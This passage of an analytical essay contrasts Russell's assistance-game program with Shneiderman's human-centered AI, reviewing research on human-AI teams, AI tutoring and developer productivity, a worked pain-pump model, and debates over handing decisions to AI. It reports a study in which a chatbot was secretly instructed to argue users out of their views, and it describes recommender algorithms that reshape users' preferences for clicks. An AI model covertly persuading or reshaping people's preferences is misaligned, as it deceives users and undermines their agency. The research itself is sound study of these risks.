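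Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that sorted or predicted. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 26 the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Hardly any of these studies were in the earlier analysis, but the pattern was the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

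The second figure is less certain. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers, although an AI from a different developer checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages or sample sizes.

Vaccaro and colleagues report in 2026 that AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions, while the two were about equal on creative tasks. The earlier contrast between deciding and creating may therefore partly reflect which partner was stronger. They do not include that contrast among the findings on complementarity they highlight. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over the person alone.

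In both comparisons, experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI had better results. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show anything. The 2026 result rests on more evidence, but it is still a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A benefit from dividing the work would make sense for the hotel reviews, where the losses came from the person and the AI each making the whole decision and one of them then choosing. Complementarity is also easier when the person knows something the machine cannot find out, as in the Minecraft study of AssistanceZero, where only the human player could see the blueprint.

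### What students learn with AI

Neither meta-analysis covers the third test, which matters most in education, where exercises are meant to improve what students can do afterward. An AI can pass the first test but fail the third. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version that gave hints like a tutor avoided this harm.

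Unrestricted access to AI does not always harm learning, however. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. A week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead.

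The benefit seems to depend on what students ask the AI to do. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61 percent of the AI users had worked with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9 percent had it do the work for them. Those who had the AI do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but had no such advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the students chose how to use the AI, and those who delegated the essay may have cared less about learning.

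Three randomized trials published in 2026 took AI tutors into ordinary classes, with very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half of them, teachers built two of the four weekly lessons around Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly responds with questions. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. After about eight weeks, these students scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on a mathematics test written by an outside organization, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

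In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these students spent the sessions on Khan Academy, a website of practice exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what one would expect from the same exercises without AI, based on earlier research.

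In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) found that adding an AI assistant to courses harmed students. They randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland either to add the assistant to their course websites or to teach as usual. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant, and recorded participation on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

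| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in grades 7 and 8 | Grades 6 to 8, behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Who started a conversation | The teacher, as part of the lesson | Mostly the student | The student |
| How much students used the AI | 69% for 12 hours or more | On a third of practice days, for the median student | About 15% used it at all |
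| Usual style of help | Guiding questions | Guiding questions | Direct answers |
| Outcome | Outside test, +0.26 | District test, +0.06 to +0.08 a year | Course grades, −0.37 |

Differences in use explain much of the gap between the first two trials. Almost every student in Tennessee tried Khanmigo, but the median student seldom turned to it after a mistake. Only 17 percent of sessions with an error included a message to the tutor, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The trial therefore shows little about what a student could learn from talking to Khanmigo at length. It does show that struggling students may seldom use a tutor if they have to ask it for help. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reading tutor for younger children. Nearly half of those left to use it by themselves never did, despite having time set aside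 for it.

In Sierra Leone, asking for help was part of the lesson, and students got better at it. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions that only asked for a solution fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the last. But the trial tested Gemini together with a lesson structure and a teacher, so it can't show how much Gemini contributed by itself. The estimated effect is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained most.

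The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that the effect is too large to believe given how few students used the assistant. The arithmetic supports him. An earlier draft by the Maryland team, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which was not significant by the usual standard. If the whole loss had come from the 15 percent who used the assistant, their grades would have had to fall by an average of nearly two standard deviations, enough to take a typical student close to the bottom of the class.

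Either something else about the assistant's presence changed how people taught or studied, or much of the difference is due to chance, which is a real possibility with only 30 instructors. Course grades are also less uniform than scores on a common test. The trial is still a good reason not to assume that adding a chatbot to a course is harmless, and Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is holding off on a wider release. The trial is poor evidence about AI tutoring, since only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward answers.

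A larger group of universities had better results when instructors designed the use of AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a learning gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. This fits the view that AI works best as part of an instructor's teaching plan.

Holding back the AI's help does not always lead to better results. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a rule that students had to read the material themselves before consulting the tutor. Students with unrestricted access did 0.21 standard deviations better than those under the rule. The 334 participants were university students preparing for an exam with money at stake, so they had more reason than most to use the tutor for learning. Such a rule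 may hinder motivated students even if it protects unmotivated ones.

When a professional uses AI, it may harm someone other than the user. FutureEd reports on a randomized trial in which teachers received an AI assistant for planning lessons, making materials and giving feedback. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and students of the initially weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that teachers were using the AI as a crutch. A designer who asked only the teachers whether the assistant was helpful would have missed these effects on students.

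### Software developers

Programmers were among the first professionals to use generative AI every day, and researchers have tested both their speed and what they learn.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of how AI affects working speed. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

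In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither estimate ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had declined to take part or withheld some of their tasks rather than risk having to work without AI. The tools have improved again since then, so the slowdown found in 2025 applies to a particular generation of tools. The developers' misjudgment is likely to matter for longer, because companies often rely on users' impressions to decide whether a tool helps.

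The reluctance to work without AI could mean that the tools had become very useful or that developers had become dependent on them, and measuring speed cannot show which. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested skill directly. They had 52 developers, most early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished about as fast as those who coded by hand, but averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the other group. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did better than people who had the assistant write the code, which resembles what Contractor and Reyes saw among students.

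This trial covered a single short session, so it shows that people learned less of something new, not that experienced developers lose what they already know. Results in other professions are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts rather than just accept them. If so, a tool that suits experts may be wrong for trainees.

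### When the AI does better alone

In both meta-analyses, pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. In the 2024 figures, the losses came on tasks where the AI was the stronger partner, and the number of such tasks is growing quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

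In 2025, a freelancer working with an AI had to beat little more than the freelancer's own unaided work to show complementarity. Now, on about two projects in five, the pair would also have to beat an AI that is at least as good as the freelancer. On the remaining 59 percent, the professional's work was better than the AI's. The index does not include pairs, so freelancers working with Fable 5.2 might still do better than either alone. But a company that chose a human-led design in 2025 because the AI was weak would have to test it again. The company can't rely on published research for this, because peer review is so slow that many of the models in the 2026 meta-analysis are already out of date.

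Defenders of HCAI reply that accuracy and speed were never the only goals. Vaccaro and colleagues partly agree, noting that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between a person working with AI and a person working alone. Shneiderman goes further, arguing that people, not machines, are responsible for what happens, so they must be able to anticipate what their tools will do. He also cares about people's confidence in their own abilities. He would rather give an older person a small dishwasher built into the dinner table than a robot that clears the plates, even if the robot would save more effort.

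Responsibility is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't do much to justify having that person decide every case. Human involvement added four wrong decisions per hundred on the hotel reviews, and some of these would harm honest hotel owners. A person who cannot tell when the AI is wrong takes the blame for its mistakes without preventing many of them, and people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Someone could instead be responsible for choosing the system, testing it and answering complaints, much as Shneiderman proposes for airbags.

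People can reliably report how satisfied they are, even if they misjudge how much time they save. Less AI doesn't always make them more satisfied. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who could use AI rated their enjoyment of the task 11 percent higher. An older person might also prefer the robot to the dishwasher. Shneiderman's example is stronger if doing things for oneself has a value beyond enjoyment, which experiments on performance can't settle.

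The argument about preserving skill is easier to quantify. Xu lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of autonomous systems, and a person who has lost them is of little help when the AI fails. Suppose the website lets the AI check reviews alone, and its staff's accuracy falls from 55 to 45 percent for lack of practice. Keeping them involved would lower accuracy by 4 points when the AI was working and raise it by 10 when it was not. It would be worthwhile only if the AI was unavailable more than 29 percent of the time. If mistakes during an outage did ten times as much damage as ordinary ones, the threshold would drop to about 4 percent. The case for accepting worse results to preserve skill is therefore weak for hotel reviews and much stronger in a cockpit or an operating room. Even there, people can keep their skills in other ways, as pilots do when they practice emergencies in a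 simulator.

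## Satisfying preferences or preserving agency

Experiments on performance cannot show how much it matters that people decide things for themselves. The two programs approach this question differently, and a hospital pump for pain medication illustrates the difference. Only the patient can feel how bad the pain is, but a patient who takes too much of the drug can die.

Shneiderman describes four versions of the pump, one for each corner of his square of automation and human control:

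- A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times, whatever the patient wants.
- An automated pump chooses the doses itself from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, none of which measures the pain the patient feels.
- A patient-controlled pump gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger. An interlock then blocks further doses for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and limits the total over one to four hours.
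- The version he prefers keeps the trigger, but sensors and machine learning set the dose to suit the patient and the disease. It also has to prevent overdoses, which the same lockout and total limit would do.

In the fourth version, the patient decides when to take a dose and the software decides how large it is, within limits that neither can change. The patient can find out how the pump works and why the limits matter. Staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures, review the logs and collect data for the next model.

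### The pump as an assistance game

A researcher in Russell's program would start from what the pump does not know. The numbers here illustrate the reasoning and are not a clinical model. Suppose the pain is either severe or mild, and the pump gives probability $p$ to its being severe. A dose is worth +10 to a patient in severe pain and −8 to a patient in mild pain, who gets the side effects for little relief. Withholding the dose is worth 0. The pump can also ask, which costs 1 because it disturbs the patient, and then do as the patient says. If patients always answer correctly, the two active options are worth

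$$\text{dose}=10p-8(1-p)=18p-8,\qquad \text{ask}=10p-1$$

At $p=0.4$, giving the dose is worth −0.8 and asking is worth 3, so the pump asks. Above $p=0.875$, giving the dose without asking is better, because the answer would rarely change the pump's decision.

Now suppose 20 percent of answers are wrong, perhaps because patients are groggy after an anesthetic. The value of asking falls to

$$0.8\times10p-0.2\times8(1-p)-1=9.6p-2.6$$

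and the pump asks in fewer cases:

| Patient's answers | Pump withholds without asking | Pump asks | Pump doses without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | $p$ below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.875 | above 0.875 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | $p$ below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.64 | above 0.64 |

The pump defers, and stops deferring, for the same reasons as the machine in the off-switch game. In a hospital, it would therefore most often bypass confused or very ill patients, who are also the least able to object.

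So far the patient cares only about pain and side effects. But a preference in Russell's sense covers everything a person cares about, and that can include making the decision. Suppose patients value deciding for themselves at $v$, which the pump adds to the value of asking. The hardest case for asking is $p=1$, when the pump is certain that the pain is severe and a question can only waste time or produce a wrong answer. If asking costs $c$ and the patient errs with probability $e$, the pump always asks as long as

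$$v\ge c+10e$$

An accurate patient must therefore value deciding at no less than 1, and a patient who errs 20 percent of the time must value it at no less than 3.

Russell's approach can thus give patients as much say over each dose as Shneiderman's trigger does. But in the assistance game, the patient's control depends on their preferences, so it lasts only while $v$ is high enough. If the error rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, a patient who values deciding at 3 loses the final word in some cases. The pump also has to estimate $v$, and behavior is poor evidence of it. A patient who lets the pump take over may be glad to have one less thing to think about, or may be too tired to protest.

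Shneiderman's designer instead guarantees control. The trigger works whether the patient values deciding at 0 or at 30, and nobody has to estimate the number. However, the guarantee also applies to patients who do not want it. For an exhausted patient who would happily let the pump treat her overnight, $v$ is negative, and she has to wake up in pain to squeeze the trigger.

The programs would also handle the danger of an overdose differently. Suppose that one more dose would relieve severe pain but has a chance $q$ of stopping the patient's breathing, which the pump counts as a loss of 10,000. The dose is then worth $10-10{,}000q$, so the pump gives it if $q$ is below 0.001. If the pump estimates $q$ at 0.0005 when it is really 0.005, it will give a dose with a true value of −40. A lockout would block that dose without estimating anything, but it would also block a safe dose for a patient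 who is still in agony five minutes after the last one. A patient who has had too much morphine is usually too sleepy to squeeze the trigger, so requiring a squeeze offers some protection that a pump dosing without asking would lack.

### Help that makes people dependent

Russell does not want machines to do everything for people. He argues that, in the long run, people do not want to lose their abilities and autonomy, so a machine that understood their preferences would sometimes refuse to help. He compares it to a parent who eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces and lets the child work it out.

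Russell takes his example of failure from E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and hardly anyone does anything purposeful. He would regard such a future as a disaster, however comfortable, and he doubts that good engineering alone could prevent it. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent adults, mostly because society would otherwise have collapsed. If machines remove that need, schools and the wider culture will have to give people other reasons to learn. The lower quiz scores of programmers who learned with an AI assistant are a small, short-term example of what worries him.

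The shoelace comparison is less reassuring when the person is an adult. A parent refuses to tie the laces because they think the child's future interests outweigh what the child is asking for now. A machine that did this would protect an adult's abilities by overruling the adult's choice. The adult could object, and in an assistance game the objection would count as evidence, but the machine might interpret it the way a parent interprets a child's complaint.

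Shneiderman settles such questions at the design stage. For example, he would build a dishwasher into an older person's dinner table. He thinks a robot that cleared the plates would erode the person's agency. With the dishwasher, she could slide the plates in herself and have them within reach for the next meal, without waiting for a robot.

This is a reasonable default, but Shneiderman has decided for the older person which help is good for her, much as Russell's machine does with the shoelaces. If severe arthritis kept her from lifting the plates, a robot would let her do more for herself, such as having friends over for dinner. A machine that learned about her could choose better than a designer who follows one rule for all older people.

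Another of Shneiderman's examples shows what such a machine might miss. Meals on Wheels programs deliver cooked food to older and disabled people, and the person who brings it may also check on them and clear the table. Recipients value the company as well as the food. Shneiderman would use AI to plan efficient routes and to match recipients with people who share their interests. An assistant that learned a recipient's preferences only from her orders could replace the visitor with a delivery robot and detect no loss, because the food would still be hot and on time. By Russell's definition, her loneliness would count heavily against this plan, but the assistant can take it into account only if its designers allowed for the possibility that she valued the visits as well as the food.

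Russell accepts that designers have to look beyond the device. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calls for a theory of how AI systems fit into society, much as city planning deals with how buildings fit into a city. Without one, the market determines which systems people get, and he thinks the results are unlikely to be good.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Critics often ask Russell whose values he intends to put into machines. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, had argued that AI cannot align with human values because people have never agreed on what those are. Gardels published Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said that nobody he knew in the field wanted to install a single set of values. He pointed to his book's proposal that machines learn a separate model for each person, predict which life that person would prefer, and treat the prediction as uncertain.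 He did not think billions of models would be too many, since Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles.

Russell also says in that passage that he prefers the word "preferences" because many readers take "value" to mean a moral code. In economics and AI, it means how desirable anything is, trivial or important. He does not expect machines to resolve moral dilemmas, and he thinks they could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe.

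This is a good answer to the charge that Russell wants to impose his own morality, but it does not address the objection that even one person's preferences are a poor target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make that objection at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their arguments apply to a general assistant that helps someone for years, in every part of life. They do not object to reward functions for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. The pain pump is probably narrow enough too.

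They argue first that preferences are not basic, because people form them from reasons and values. Suppose a patient turns down morphine on the third day because her daughter is visiting and she wants a clear head. If the daughter cancels, a nurse who knows the reason will offer the dose again, but a pump that has learned only that the patient wants less morphine that day will not. Russell could reply that the visit is part of how she ranks possible futures, so a complete model of her preferences would include it. That follows from his definition, but a machine that learns from her choices may still miss the reasons for them.

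Like Benavoli and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people cannot rank some options at all. A patient may be unable to say whether another operation would be better than going home. If she thought them exactly equal, a small advantage, such as a nicer hospital room, would decide the matter, but for most people facing such a choice it would not. A machine that has to score both options may steer her toward one of them even though she cannot rank them.

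Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose training a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not presume to know what a person wants, an idea they credit to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. When a choice was hard, it would help the person understand the options rather than try to pick the best one. It would let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help the person harm somebody else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say developers already work this way to some extent. The people who rate answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than say what they want for themselves.

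This proposal brings the two programs closer together, because the assistant would support the patient's choice as part of its job, without having to calculate whether $v$ was high enough. But somebody has to write the standard, and any general standard will suit some people badly, just as the trigger is wrong for the patient who would rather sleep.

### Machines that change what people want

The drug in the pump can change the patient's preferences. Generous doses over a long period may leave her craving more, and a machine that tries to satisfy her current preferences will count the craving as a reason to give another dose. The trigger won't protect her, because she will squeeze it, but the total dose limit protects her by restricting her control.

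Russell argues that social media algorithms get more clicks by making users more predictable, which he thinks can mean pushing them toward extreme political views. As an invented example, suppose an algorithm shows a user one item per round, and she clicks on half of the items that suit her present tastes. Turning her into a loyal follower of one political camp takes ten rounds, during which she clicks on only 30 percent of items, but afterward she clicks on 90 percent. Over ten rounds, the algorithm gets 5 clicks by serving her present tastes and 3 by changing them. Over 100 rounds, it gets 50 and 84. Changing her tastes yields more clicks after the fifteenth round, so the algorithm has an incentive to do it only if it counts clicks over a longer period than that. It can discover which sequences of items lead to more clicks through trial and error, without understanding politics.

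Learning preferences does not automatically remove this incentive. The standard assistance game assumes that the person's goal, $\theta$, never changes. If it can change, designers have to decide which version the machine should serve. A machine that scores itself on how well it satisfies the person's current wants has the same incentive as the recommender to make those wants easier to satisfy. If it scores itself on what she wanted at the start, it gains nothing by changing her, but it will keep serving her old tastes after she has outgrown them.

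Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers can deal with some changes in preferences by treating them as learning. If someone tries a food and finds she dislikes it, a machine can aim for what she would want if she knew more. But people also practice an art so that they will come to love it, and people in bad circumstances stop wanting what they cannot have. The new preferences in these cases are not simply better informed than the old ones. To avoid manipulation, a machine would need to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to do this.

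Simple rules do not separate acceptable influence on people's preferences from manipulation. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which says that people should shape technologies and not let technologies shape them. Taken literally, this would rule out pianos, because owning one changes what a person enjoys. Measuring satisfaction is no better, because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

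*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how easily a chatbot can change people's views in everyday use. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people a month to get used to the service, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only in passing, when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

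| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was so small that the one-point change could easily be due to chance. The main reason seems to be that many participants never saw basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across any mention of it. They then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the service, and 40 percent of the group still never encountered a mention. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it averaged only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

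Another test by the same researchers suggests that hidden persuasion can work if people are already discussing the subject. They paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Other research finds that chatbots persuade well once a political conversation is under way. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

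These results make it less likely that an ordinary assistant could quietly change its users' politics on a subject they rarely discuss. They are weaker evidence against Russell's argument about recommenders. A recommender chooses everything in a user's feed, so it doesn't depend on the user to raise a subject, and it can learn from millions of clicks which items influence users. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, so it may have been less lasting than the table suggests.

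The experiment is also awkward for Shneiderman, who wants people to be able to see what a system is doing, because the most visible persuasion was by far the most effective. Visibility still matters, because people can examine an open argument, look for a reply and reject it. Changing someone's mind a lot through open argument may therefore respect their agency more than changing it slightly through hidden persuasion. How much an AI changes people's preferences is a poor measure of how much harm it has done.

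### When people want different things

Unlike a pump that serves one patient, a hospital has to choose between patients, for example when two call and only one nurse is free. In his reply to Gardels, Russell considers a machine that adds up everybody's utilities, the numbers that represent how much each person wants each outcome. If a decision affects only people in one culture, the total reflects only their preferences. Russell says that a decision affecting people with conflicting preferences requires trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations or a company makes it.

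A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955) supports adding. Suppose that each person's choices are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, that the same is true of the machine, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the machine must then maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities:

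$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because people who did not know whose place they would occupy should treat each place as equally likely.

But equal weights do not settle who sees the nurse first, because utility has no natural unit. Suppose Ana would gain 4 from the first visit and Ben would gain 6, so the nurse goes to Ben. Now double every number in Ana's utility function. She would still make the same choices, but she now gains 8, so the nurse goes to her. Russell's third principle makes behavior the ultimate source of information about preferences, but Ana's behavior cannot show which scale is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that comparisons between people need a moral justification of their own. In practice, patients who learn that the strongest preference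 wins also have a reason to exaggerate.

Russell does more than add up preferences. He says that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious reason for killing them "every time", and that this limits how much weight such beliefs can have. A plain sum does not guarantee this. If a killing takes a million points from the victim and gives one point to each of two million believers, it raises the total. Russell's limit is therefore an extra rule, and it works much like one of Shneiderman's interlocks.

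Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rely much more on such rules. They want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate standards for it to follow, as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers would favor building it, but a negotiated standard might let copyright holders veto it. Patients, doctors and regulators could set the pump's dose limit through a similar process.

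The difficulty is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can use separate systems when one person's choice hardly affects anyone else, and that minimum safety standards are easier to negotiate than a ranking of everybody's preferences. They also suggest using rules that people would agree to if they negotiated. That saves time, but somebody has to predict what they would agree to, which may be as hard as inferring their preferences.

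Animals cannot take part in a negotiation, and Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences. Several comments on *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book, object that the principle gives animals no standing of their own. As written, it would have a machine protect animals only to the extent that people care about them.

### Leaving decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about what people should still decide if a machine decides better, which is the pump's problem on the scale of a whole society. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive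 less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke out against letting AI take over society's decisions.

Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but also that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. These remarks are compatible if deciding for oneself is worth more than a better result in some cases but not in others. The value of deciding, $v$, can vary in the same way in the pump example.

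*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios, which published Mills's article, had blurred the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they were building.

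Altman and Amodei take similar public positions on the central question. Both reject handing government to AI, and both run companies that automate increasingly complex work. But handing over tasks one at a time can amount to handing over government. A hospital might let AI set the doses, then assign the beds, then divide the budget. The AI could do each task better, and the staff could still end up with little to decide. The pump's calculation would not reflect this, because it values each decision separately and ignores how many are left. Russell's definition of a preference is broad enough to include a wish to keep running the hospital, but the designers would have to put that wish into the model.

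Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science anymore. People could then keep every formal right to decide but be unable to use those rights well. In the pump example, they would be like patients who answer at random. For the pump to always ask such patients, they would have to value deciding for themselves at 6 or more, on a scale where relief from severe pain is worth 10.

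## Why similar names came to stand for different research

Researchers in both programs aim to keep people in charge of machines, but the two groups rarely work on the same problems, partly because Russell and Shneiderman set out to prevent different accidents.

### Two kinds of accident

Russell fears a capable machine that works exactly as designed but has the wrong objective. He defended this worry against the psychologist Steven Pinker in a podcast debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Russell said that when people list what matters to humanity, they never mention the color of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but many would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

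A powerful optimizer can change anything its objective leaves out, and Russell argues that it will typically push such things to extremes. Suppose a machine has 100 units of a resource to divide between a goal in its objective and one its designers forgot to include. Each unit given to the forgotten goal lowers the machine's score by one point, so the machine gives that goal nothing, however much people care about it.

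Pinker thought nobody would build a machine that pursued only one goal, because engineers who design a car also fit brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler rather than aiming only for speed. Russell replied that several goals still add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and that designers who write a thousand terms into a machine's objective have probably missed another million.

Shneiderman worries about accidents that have already happened. His 2021 essay lists the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, deaths in self-driving car accidents, fatal failures of missile systems running autonomously in the second Iraq War, and sudden collapses in share prices. He blames designers who start from machine autonomy. He also describes Google Flu Trends, a project that began in 2008 and predicted flu outbreaks from Google searches. It worked for a while, but then people began to search in new ways, Google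 revised its search algorithms, and the predictions became so poor that the company shut the project down. Predicting flu was an objective people wanted, and the remedy was for somebody to notice that the predictions no longer matched actual outbreaks.

Researchers who blame the objective will look for a better theory of objectives, while those who blame poor supervision will work on displays, logs and overrides. Some failures can prompt both responses. Russell told Pinker that Yann LeCun had said only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about click-through, LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the incorrect objective. Russell takes this as proof that a sophisticated company can make the mistake. It also illustrates Shneiderman's remedy, since people at the company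 recognized the problem and changed the system, although only after deploying it worldwide.

### Where the two men started

Russell's own field had long taken objectives for granted. In the Future of Life Institute debate, he traced this habit to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Much later, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed a theory of rational choice that requires a person's preferences to be consistent but does not explain how anyone might rationally arrive at them. Russell accepts some of the blame for bringing this approach into AI, because the first three editions of his textbook also treated objectives as given. His program keeps the rational agent but drops the assumption that the agent knows its objective. This is a correction to a mathematical theory, and he and his colleagues have mostly used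 mathematics to make it.

As an undergraduate in mathematics and physics, Shneiderman wrote enthusiastically about AI. He changed his mind after he started teaching data processing at a community college, where students struggled with things that seemed obvious to him. Later, at Indiana University, the psychologist Richard Mayer trained him to run experiments on people. In 1982 Shneiderman coined the term *direct manipulation* for interfaces that let people act on visible objects in quick, reversible steps and see the result at once, as when they drag a file into a trash can. His later design rules for AI extend this idea, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's review of his book also connects his work to aviation psychologists such as Earl Wiener and Nadine Sarter.

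### The debates with Pattie Maes

The disagreement over machines that learn what people want is older than either program's name. In January and March 1997, Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences on computer interfaces. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

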